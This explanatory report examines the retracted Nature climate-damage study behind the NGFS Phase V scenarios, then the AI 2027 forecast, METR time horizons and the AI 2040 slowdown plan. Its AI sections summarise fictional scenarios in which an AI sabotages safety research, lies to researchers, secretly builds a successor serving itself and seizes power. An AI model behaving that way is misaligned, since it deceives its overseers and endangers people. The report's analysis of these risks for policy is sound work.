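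Economists usually estimate this sensitivity by checking whether a region's economy grew more slowly after an unusually hot or wet year, and assume that people will respond to future warming in the same way. As Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska explain in *Measuring economic losses caused by climate change*, economists disagree about how long the effect lasts. Suppose a lasting rise in temperature immediately lowers output by 1 percent. If it does nothing more, output stays 1 percent below its old path. If it also takes away 0.3 percent in each of the next ten years, the total loss is about 4 percent. If those yearly losses never stop, the total after fifty years is about 15 percent.

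The network's earlier function, by Kalkuhl and Wenz, counted only the immediate effect of average temperature. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in *Nature* that also counted temperature swings, several measures of rainfall, and effects lasting up to ten years. The NGFS attributes most of the increase in estimated losses to the longer-lasting effects.

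Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska, economists at the European Central Bank, found in *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* that published damage functions put the cost of one further degree of warming anywhere from 1 to 25 percent of world GDP. They defend the choice of the Kotz, Levermann and Wenz function partly because its estimates are high, arguing that people who test banks should be cautious. The network had previously been cautious in another way, by using the 95th percentile of the older function's estimates. In Phase V it switched to the median, and a bank could easily have missed that this was the median of an unusually pessimistic study.

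The new function also changed how much climate policy appears to achieve. Under the old one, warming lowered GDP in 2050 by about 5 percent in the Current Policies scenario and 2 percent in Net Zero 2050, so policy saved about 3 percent of GDP. Under the new one, the losses were 15 and 7 percent, so policy saved 8 percent. By this comparison, a policy package costing 5 percent of GDP would have cost more than it saved in 2023, but less in 2024. The NGFS warned that nobody should rely on the scenarios alone for such a cost-benefit analysis.

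The network also pointed out that even a 30 percent loss by 2100 would leave the world much richer than today. Its arithmetic is slightly off, though. It expects the economy to grow by 215 percent without climate change and by more than 150 percent with it, but taking 30 percent from the larger economy leaves growth of about 120 percent.

The modellers adjust demand in NiGEM until its GDP matches the loss from the damage function, so running NiGEM could not have revealed a bad damage estimate. Any error in the estimate carries into the results that banks use.

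### Uzbekistan in the year 2000

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz used economic data for regions within countries. The figures for Uzbekistan came from United Nations reports up to 1999 and from the national statistical agency after that. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the older figures were wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that account for local prices. As the Daily Herald reported, the combined data showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90 percent in 2000, although no such collapse had happened.

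One country can matter this much because an ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so missing a growth rate by 90 percentage points counts 900 times as much as missing it by 3. The estimates therefore shift strongly towards fitting the false collapse, using only the variables in the regression, which include the weather of the preceding ten years.

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the problem by repeating the analysis with one country removed at a time. Removing any country other than Uzbekistan made little difference. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss by 2100 fell from 62 to 23 percent, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. The Potsdam researchers corrected the data and revised their method in August 2025, with a very different result.

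| Analysis | Loss of world income by about 2050 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 19% | 11–29% |
| Critics' version without Uzbekistan | 6% | – |
| Potsdam researchers' revision | 17% | 6–31% |

Removing Uzbekistan's faulty data cuts the original estimate by two thirds, whereas the Potsdam researchers' revision lowers it only from 19 to 17 percent. Besides correcting those data, the researchers dropped growth rates that compared figures from two different sources and added a term for economic trends unrelated to climate. PIK reports the combined effect of these changes, so readers cannot tell how much correcting the data alone would have changed the estimate. The institute says the revised estimate is less sensitive to Uzbekistan, and that leaving the country out now gives a result within the main uncertainty range.

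The other published critique may be more damaging. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that the original study treated regions of the same country as almost independent evidence. Schötz works partly at PIK, the same institute as the study's authors. A recession or a change of government usually affects a whole country, and Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between its regions in the part of growth that the model left unexplained. If someone only wanted to estimate a national average, 20 regions with this correlation would be worth about one and a half independent ones:

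20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) = 1.5

After allowing for this, Schötz found no significant effect of average temperature and little support for effects lasting many years. Those lasting effects had caused most of the increase in the network's projected losses. The original study had concluded that the damage from high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but in Schötz's version that does not happen before 2100. The harm from warming cannot be measured precisely with these data, but this does not show that warming is harmless.

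The Potsdam researchers responded by allowing for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, because they found very little beyond that distance. Schötz had reported a correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country that are more than 1,000 kilometres apart. The two findings may be compatible, since most distant pairs of regions lie in different countries, where Schötz found almost no correlation. If so, the 500-kilometre limit leaves out the strong correlation between distant regions of large countries such as Russia and the US, and the revised range is still too narrow.

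### The retraction and what followed

The Potsdam researchers told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticism. *Nature* decided that their changes were too extensive for a correction, and the paper was withdrawn with their agreement on 3 December 2025. PIK announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the researchers would submit a new version for peer review.

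In a notice on its website on 22 August, the NGFS had told users that the researchers had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That described the new central estimate fairly, but the notice left out the wider range and the critics' much lower figure. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) asked users to take it into account when interpreting Phase V. It promised an updated method in the next release, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on future scenarios.

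*A huge retraction, the usual playbook, and reason for optimism*, from AEI, a conservative American think tank, objected that the only proper response was to ignore the affected results. Anyone who needs a number for 2050 would find that hard to dispute. The US Federal Reserve left the network in January 2025, months before *Nature* published the critiques, so the retraction cannot have been the reason.

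In July 2026 the NGFS made scenario work one of its three priorities for the next two years. By late October its list of recent publications included a new guide for supervisors but no new long-term scenarios. Users were still waiting for a replacement more than a year after the August notice.

### Did openness work?

The case for openness is strong. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz had published their data and code, which critics used to repeat the analysis. The NGFS had also named its source, so it could list what the faulty estimate affected: all of NiGEM's results for physical risk, alone or combined with transition risk; one set of runs from an integrated assessment model; and the GDP losses labelled "Kotz-Wenz". Results for transition risk alone were otherwise unaffected, as were the separate estimates for storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves, so a bank studying only the effects of a carbon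 tax could continue its work. If the NGFS had written only that warming would badly hurt the economy, nobody could have found the mistake or known which conclusions to withdraw.

People outside the network have used this openness to question other parts of the chain. In *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, Mike Coffin of the think tank Carbon Tracker called it "very surprising" that oil prices rise in all of the network's scenarios, including those in which the world uses far less oil.

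But a published link can still go unchecked. Peer reviewers missed the error, and the NGFS built its new losses on the study seven months after publication. Pielke's *Too Big to Fail* quotes a warning from the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby, which had asked why the network relied on one paper when economists agreed so little about damages. The question was a good one, although banks have an interest in low estimates of their future losses. Hopper, a researcher at the institute, says he sent his criticism to the study's lead author and the editors of *Nature* and never got a reply.

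The mistake had larger consequences because the damage estimates were shared. Ortec Finance, which sells risk software to financial institutions, added the Phase V damages to its product. If a hundred banks had used them and all found large losses, a supervisor might have taken this for broad agreement, even though every result would have depended on the same Uzbek figures. Schötz's critique described a similar lack of independence among regions.

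The supervisory stress tests listed in Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* used releases of the network's work that did not contain the faulty estimate. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second release, Singapore the third, and Hong Kong and Japan the fourth. A vendor's adoption of the data also does not show that any bank changed its lending or held more capital because of them, so the episode is better evidence of how an error can spread than of financial harm.

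### Versions, tests and alternatives

Because the network numbers its releases, users could avoid the bad estimate by going back to Phase IV. But that also meant going back to older climate policies and to the 95th percentile of the older damage function. A corrected Phase V, with everything else unchanged, would have isolated the effect of the retraction. Versioning could have made the repair much faster, though it would not have found the error.

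Removing one country at a time from the data would have revealed the problem before November 2024. The Potsdam researchers had run other checks, including statistical tests to decide how many years of effects to include, but those tests also assumed that regions were independent. The network's uncertainty ranges could not reveal the problem either, because they came from 1,000 versions of the damage function, all estimated from the same data. The critics' estimate of 6 percent was outside the original study's likely range of 11 to 29 percent.

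A rough calculation shows how such a test could have affected the central banks' estimate. If the network's 15 percent loss had changed in proportion to the study's own estimate, it would have fallen to about 14 percent with the researchers' revision and to about 5 percent, the same as in Phase IV, without Uzbekistan. The NGFS would have had to explain why its headline result depended on one country, and it would probably have postponed the new function.

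Alternative damage functions would have helped even if nobody had noticed the problem with Uzbekistan's data. With Aerts and colleagues' range of 1 to 25 percent for one further degree of warming, the invented bank would have extra losses of 4 to 100 million euros. A supervisor who saw this range would know that the choice of function affected the estimated loss more than almost anything about the bank. But banks could then choose the most convenient number, which shared scenarios are meant to prevent. Supervisors can avoid this by requiring every bank to report results for the same low, middle and high functions.

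Agreeing on these three would be difficult. Pielke, in *Questionable Climate Scenarios for Central Bankers*, cites a survey in which Kalkuhl and Wenz's function gave the highest damages of all the studies compared. Aerts and colleagues, who compared the function with a different set of studies, call its estimates "rather modest". Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report that recommends the NGFS publish ranges as well, but suggests 44 to 88 percent at 3 degrees of warming, far above anything in Phase V. The alternatives also need to be independent of each other. Leonie Wenz co-wrote both the network's old function and its replacement, so a bank that compared only those two would not have had a fully independent second estimate.

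## AI 2027 and the length of tasks that AI can complete

After *Nature* retracted the damage study, the NGFS could list the results that depended on it. Making such a list is much harder for a story. The best-known story about AI's future, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 along with several forecasting models, and people still disagree about how much of the story depends on those models. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until AI either kills almost everyone in 2030 or starts an age of prosperity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, until 2040.

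### From computing power to a vote

The British scenarios leave out new UK government policy. AI 2027 includes government policy throughout because its team wanted to predict what would happen.

| Step | Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Late 2025 | OpenBrain has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4, and is building data centres for ten times more. |
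| AI capability | March 2027 | OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. |
| Faster AI research | March to December 2027 | AI takes over the work of improving AI and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. |
| Rivalry | From February 2027 | China steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays a few months behind. |
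| Effect on society | October 2027 | AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by one point in a year. |
| Policy choice | October 2027 | A committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI that may be working against it. |
| Outcome | By 2030 | Extinction or prosperity, depending on the ending. |

The arithmetic is clearest for the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each milestone, the team estimated how long people would need to reach the next one without AI, then divided that time by how much AI speeds up the work. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a rounded example in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). If people would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, reaching the next milestone takes 0.6 years, or about seven months. The team based the speed-ups on rough calculations and surveys.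 Lifland considers the estimates of time needed without AI the weakest part, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

AI 2027 has no similar calculation for AI's effect on society. A footnote gives the quarter of remote jobs and the one-point rise in unemployment together, without deriving one from the other. The Anthropic Institute's economists needed five paths and two frictions to get from the tasks AI can do to an unemployment rate.

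### How much does the vote explain?

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest AI, may be sabotaging research that could expose its real goals. The evidence is inconclusive, China is two months behind, and the company managers and officials on the committee would lose power if they slowed down. In the race ending, they vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and Agent-4 secretly designs a successor to serve Agent-4's interests. Governments come to rely on that successor, robots build a new economy, and in 2030 AI releases biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, two of the ten members switch sides, and the committee votes 6–4 against continuing to use Agent-4.

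The good ending depends on much more than those two votes. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and the company goes back to a weaker AI that reasons in readable English. The president has OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. Within about three months, researchers find a training method that actually gives an AI the intended goals. China's AI also has harmful goals, but it is weaker and accepts a deal. If the training method had failed, the same vote might only have delayed the disaster.

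An invented example shows how two endings can exaggerate the effect of a policy. Suppose researchers would succeed in controlling AI in 40 of 100 worlds if the committee voted to slow down, and in 10 of 100 if it did not. The vote would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points. But a writer who takes one of the 40 successes for the first ending and one of the 90 failures for the second makes the vote look decisive. The team gives no such percentages, so a legislator can't learn from AI 2027 how much a slowdown would help.

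Lifland told AXRP that the people in the slowdown ending could not have been confident of success, and that all the authors would agree. The team tried for some time to write an ending with a longer slowdown, which would work even if the problem took more than a few months to solve, but could not find a version in which the behaviour of the US and China seemed realistic. This failed attempt may be more useful to a government than the published ending, because it suggests that a pause by one country gains little time. The last step of the race ending, in which the AI kills everyone, is also uncertain. Lifland now thinks it less than 50 percent likely that an AI in this position would do so, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

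The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027, six months before the vote, as the last point in *AI 2027* that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team has run more than 30 role-playing exercises that start in that month, with participants such as AI researchers and congressional staff. The same assumptions about technology evidently allow very different policies. In some exercises governments leave everything to the leading company, in others China invades Taiwan, and a few end in world war.

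### How METR times a task

The team's published argument for a superhuman coder in March 2027 relies on the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

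METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. It can take this form:

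p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. With a horizon of two hours and b set to 1 for illustration, the AI system has an 80 percent chance at a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance at an eight-hour task. For someone who needs 80 percent reliability, the system's horizon is therefore half an hour.

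The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. An AI system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person, and it can't necessarily work alone for two hours. Its chance of success also isn't 50% on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

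METR's human workers are also new to each problem. An employee who knows the company's code would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of that employee's work. Most jobs involve other people and have results that no computer can score, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but from very different levels. METR leaves out the times of people who failed, which can produce odd results. AXRP's interviewer pointed out that if only one person in 10,000 could do a certain kind of task, and did it in an hour, an AI that managed it 30 percent of the time would score a horizon of less than an hour. Lifland agreed but added that few of METR's workers fail.

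### Three months, four months or seven

The Government Office for Science, citing METR, reports that the length of tasks that AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It warns that this does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. The 180-fold increase amounts to about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months (93 days).

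METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates of the trend, depending on where it starts. The right-hand columns below project each trend forward from 12 hours in February 2026. Eighty hours is two working weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink any slow-progress scenario once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Passes 80 hours in |
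|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | August 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | February 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 210 hours | October 2026 |

The British figures match the fastest of these trends, as expected, because they cover almost the same period. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which AI improves by trial and error, makes up a large share of spending on computing. An official who chose the 2019 trend would expect to have ten more months to prepare than one who chose the 2024 trend, and METR's data do not show which trend is right.

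The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Largely because of such revisions, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

The data are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) adds that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. It also reports that METR first estimated the task length for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the British figure, at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after finding a statistical mistake.

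In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published time horizons and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In October it still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If the fastest trend continued, AI's time horizon passed 80 hours that month. METR's figures could not have shown this, so a government that had tied a policy to the 80-hour mark would not have known from them that it was time to act.

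### A curve that reaches infinity

An exponential trend with the team's four-month doubling time would not produce the superhuman coder by March 2027. In its timeline model, the team therefore gave a 45 percent chance to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. It gave another 45 percent to an ordinary exponential and 10 percent to something slower.

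The consequences of the 10 percent are easy to calculate if one ignores the model's other adjustments. When the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, all the doublings together, however many there are, take:

d / (1 − r)

With d at 4 months and r at 0.9, this is 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The formula doesn't contain today's horizon, so the horizon would become infinite on the same date whether AI can now do one-hour tasks or only one-second tasks. The next table starts from a horizon of one hour in March 2025, roughly METR's estimate for the best model at the time, and shows when AI could do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours.

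| Each doubling takes | One-year tasks | Infinite horizon after |
|---|---|---|
| The same time | November 2028 | Never |
| 5% less time | Early 2028 | 80 months |
| 10% less time | June 2027 | 40 months |
| 20% less time | September 2026 | 20 months |

Changing the 10 percent to 5 or 20 percent moves the date by more than half a year in either direction. Lifland told AXRP that the team picked 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable, and had not allowed for any uncertainty about that value.

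The arguments for some curve of this kind are stronger than those for the specific value of 0.9. Lifland expects AI to eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. That would mean an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. Going from hundred-year to five-hundred-year projects also takes far fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. But both arguments are about the far end of the curve, and neither is a reason to expect it to bend before 2027. METR compared several curves on data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

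titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the model in June 2025. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who went through its roughly 300 lines of code. Much of the criticism concerned the faster-than-exponential curve and the lack of a justification for it. Lifland had released an improved version eleven days earlier, but titotal maintained that most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic reply, defends the use of imperfect models, though its writer had also distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thinks titotal was right to test the model against past data but sometimes demanded too close a match.

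Lifland accepted some of the technical objections and changed the model. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. But Lifland rejected what he saw as titotal's general dismissal of this kind of forecasting. The team argues that people will make decisions about AI anyway, and that a published model at least lets others find its mistakes. That is a good argument for publishing the code, and titotal's critique is evidence for it. Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for independent tests of influential timeline models, which titotal did in spare time.

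### A model used as a sanity check

Kokotajlo has explained that the team used its timeline model mostly as a sanity check. The year 2027 came from his median forecast for AGI, which he had based on general arguments about training AI for long tasks and on a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided against it because this would have taken a lot of work and changed none of the implications. It would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Other forecasts had more influence on the story, as the team copied its computing figures directly into the text and an early forecast of AI's goals determined Agent-4's goals.

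Because Kokotajlo had chosen 2027 before the model was finished, titotal's critique of the model damages the story less than it seems to. But the model also supports the story less than a reader might assume. People who believed in 2027 chose its most important settings, and a small change in one of them can easily move the date, as the table above shows. As a check on the story's date, the model can catch a gross error, but it can hardly distinguish 2027 from 2029.

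It also means that corrections do not change the story. After the July 2025 change, a note gives the later date, but the superhuman coder still arrives in March 2027 and the vote still takes place in October. Nobody has worked out what else would differ if these events happened two years later, such as whether China would still be two months behind.

The title *AI 2027* added to the confusion. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found it odd because the forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. One author replied that each of them saw roughly 2027 as the single most likely year. Both statements can be true, since a forecaster may think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability on later years.

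### Later dates

While revising the model, the team found an error that mattered more than the shape of the curve. The team had assumed that if AI makes researchers twice as productive, AI improves twice as fast. But researchers make the easy discoveries first. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last one, researchers who are twice as productive only maintain the old pace.

The model the team released in December 2025 allows for this. Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on how much more research each improvement needs and how much more research the improved AI can do. Suppose making AI software ten times as efficient requires ten times as much accumulated research. If the better AI raises the rate of research thirtyfold, the next tenfold gain comes sooner and progress accelerates, but if it raises the rate only threefold, the next gain takes longer. The team estimates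 how much more research the improved AI can do partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones.

In the new model, Lifland raised the weight on the faster-than-exponential curve from 45 to 90 percent. The dates still moved later, largely because AI in this model speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. The later column below comes from Lifland's interview with AXRP, which was published in August 2026 but took place months earlier.

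| Median forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, automated coding | 2030 | 2032 |
| Lifland, AGI | About 2031 | 2035 |

The second row understates the change, because the milestone became easier. The 2025 definition required the AI to match a workforce with 30 copies of every programmer, each working at 30 times normal speed. The new definition only requires it to replace a company's existing programmers. Lifland also said that strong new models might make the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo still saw a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which is high enough to justify preparing for it even if 2030 is the better guess.

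### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

The team considered its forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extended existing trends. Some cover all of 2026, such as a 30 percent rise in the stock market and revenue of 35 billion dollars for the leading company, so nobody can score them before January 2027.

Time horizons have grown at least as fast as the AI 2027 team assumed. The team used a doubling time of four months, and METR's later estimate for the same period is about three. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. But AI 2027 needs even faster growth. To get from there to a working year in March 2027, the horizon would have to double about every 54 days. At METR's fastest rate, it would reach only about 260 hours, or six and a half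 working weeks, by then. The scenario also requires 80 percent reliability, while the 12-hour figure is for 50 percent. Companies may have better models that they have not released, and METR's tasks are too short to show whether the public ones are on this path.

AI 2027 predicted that by early 2026, AI would make OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 percent faster. This prediction is proving almost impossible to check. METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, but doing so requires some of them to work without AI, and hardly anyone is willing to.

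The clearest miss so far in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its competitors. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, and tells a new story in which two rivals are only one month behind. With rivals that close, the race could continue even if a committee overseeing one company voted to slow down. The government would need power over all three companies before the vote, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it takes control of OpenBrain's rivals only afterwards.

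## AI 2040, a policy recommendation written as a scenario

*AI 2027* warned governments about a race to superintelligence but did not tell them how to avoid one. In July 2026 the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* to address this. It describes Plan A, in which the US and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. The team calls this "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and does not expect governments to adopt it. The scenario is normative up to the agreement, and from then on it predicts what would happen if governments did adopt the plan.

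### From an agreement to superintelligence

*AI 2040* puts policy near the start of the chain because governments decide how fast AI may improve, rather than reacting to its improvement as they do in *AI 2027*. The table is based on Hamamoto's (2026) summary in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column for business readers.

| Year | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Driver | AI is the biggest election issue. The data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. |
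| 2029 | Policy choice | The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their AI chips and stop training new models. |
| 2030 | Policy choice | Research restarts, in public and at a limited pace. |
| 2032 | Effect on society | GDP grows by about 50 percent in a year. Fees on computing power and robots pay every American adult $45,000. |
| 2035 | AI capability | AI equals or surpasses the top experts in every field, and governments pause its progress. |
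| 2040 | Outcome | Researchers have learned to make AI trustworthy. People hand over more and more institutions to it, and regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence. |

The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin with measures they can check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, and each country inspects the other's sites. Companies can keep running existing models, but inspectors install devices that would reveal new training. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.

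In the scenario, almost all AI research is public from 2030, though people's use of AI stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries can then catch up with the leaders. Regulators let AI improve mainly through more computing power rather than better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm that has leaked.

### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote Plan A as a story partly to test it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that supporters of any large AI policy proposal try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, they ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own best interests. This test is meant to expose six faults.

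| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A pleasant phrase with no content | Someone calls for "democratic" development of AGI but cannot say who would decide what. |
| A bad analogy | Retraining helped after earlier waves of automation, but AGI could also do the jobs people retrain for. |
| Consequences nobody has thought through | The US reaches AGI before China and has no plan for the following year. |
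| Actors who ignore their incentives | Countries sign a safety treaty and never look for a way out of it. |
| Inconsistency | Governments agree to a pause before anyone has the technology to verify it. |
| Missing the main problem | A liability law does not help a company that must either trust a suspicious AI or fall behind China. |

The team found the inconsistency in its own draft and added a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the story. It says this also changed what it wants governments to do now, which is a better result than most scenario exercises produce.

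The slogan "Win the race against China" does not help a president choose between different policies for using a lead. Suppose an American company builds AGI and its Chinese rival is a year behind. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the team quotes, asks what the US would do with that year. If it does nothing, it enjoys some extra growth until China catches up. If it sabotages Chinese data centres, China has a reason to strike back while it still can. The US could spend the year making AI safe, but then the other American companies would have to wait too, which would probably take a law. It could also let AI improve itself to extend the lead, but it would then depend on systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

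The team names several limits of this test. A story follows one path and doesn't show which details matter. Its writer may become too confident, because people think events are more likely when they can easily imagine them. A plausible story also doesn't by itself make a policy good. A reader of the proposal objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be less realistic than it looks.

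### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* also describes what happens if the US chooses differently in 2029. Three of the alternatives resemble attempts to win the race.

In Plan B, the US merges its leading AI projects under the president's control and sabotages China's. The conflict moves from cyberattacks to physical attacks, and by 2031 the president is under pressure to hand power to AI or escalate towards war. In Plan C, the leading American company pauses to work on safety, but its competitors catch up and it soon resumes. A variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. In Plan D, the companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. Plan S is an indefinite international halt.

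Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how the plans would turn out if a government attempted them starting in early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan actually happening. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize power.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance the plan happens |
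|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt | – | – | – | – |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. He expects a million researcher-years of safety research under Plan A and 200 under Plan D, which is presumably part of the reason.

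The authors agree more about Plan A than about the race. They put the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A at 70 to 81 percent. Under Plan D, Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at 10 percent and Ryan Greenblatt at 55. By these estimates, Plan A raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and by at most 26 for Greenblatt. Someone who thinks the race is even safer than Greenblatt does could accept everything the team says about Plan A and still think the improvement doesn't justify the sacrifices it requires.

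The gap between 72 and 25 percent may also misstate the policy's effect, a risk with any conditional forecast. Governments that attempt Plan A probably already take the danger seriously, which would improve the odds under any plan.

### What Plan A assumes

The case for slowing down depends on superintelligence being close. The team expects companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, shares this worry but writes that anyone who doesn't should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would honour the agreement, since people have already rushed past many supposed red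 lines.

Superintelligence could also come too soon for Plan A. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI had about a 50 percent chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028, which is before the agreement in the story. As a fallback, the team suggested in August that the US might start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later. One proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would reserve perhaps a quarter of the companies' computing power for safety work that outsiders can see.

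AI 2040 recommends a treaty over a voluntary pause because the team expects the leading company to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone. If one company were two years ahead, a voluntary pause (Plan C) would look better, because that company could stop for a year and still be first. But it would also have enormous power, which is the team's other reason for wanting many companies at the frontier.

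Verification depends on chips being hard to hide. A few factories make the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, and large data centres are visible from space. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, estimates that about 1.5 percent of computing power might escape tracking. The team calculates that a cheater would need more than a decade to turn this into a decisive advantage. Alexander also warns that the scheme will stop working once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, so the team wants to reach Plan A's goals before then.

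The pause in 2035 makes sense only if AI alignment (getting AI to want what people intend) is difficult but solvable. If alignment were easy, the delay would achieve little, and if it took fifty years, the agreement would probably collapse before the problem was solved. The team accepts that a more pessimistic view of alignment is a reason to consider Plan S.

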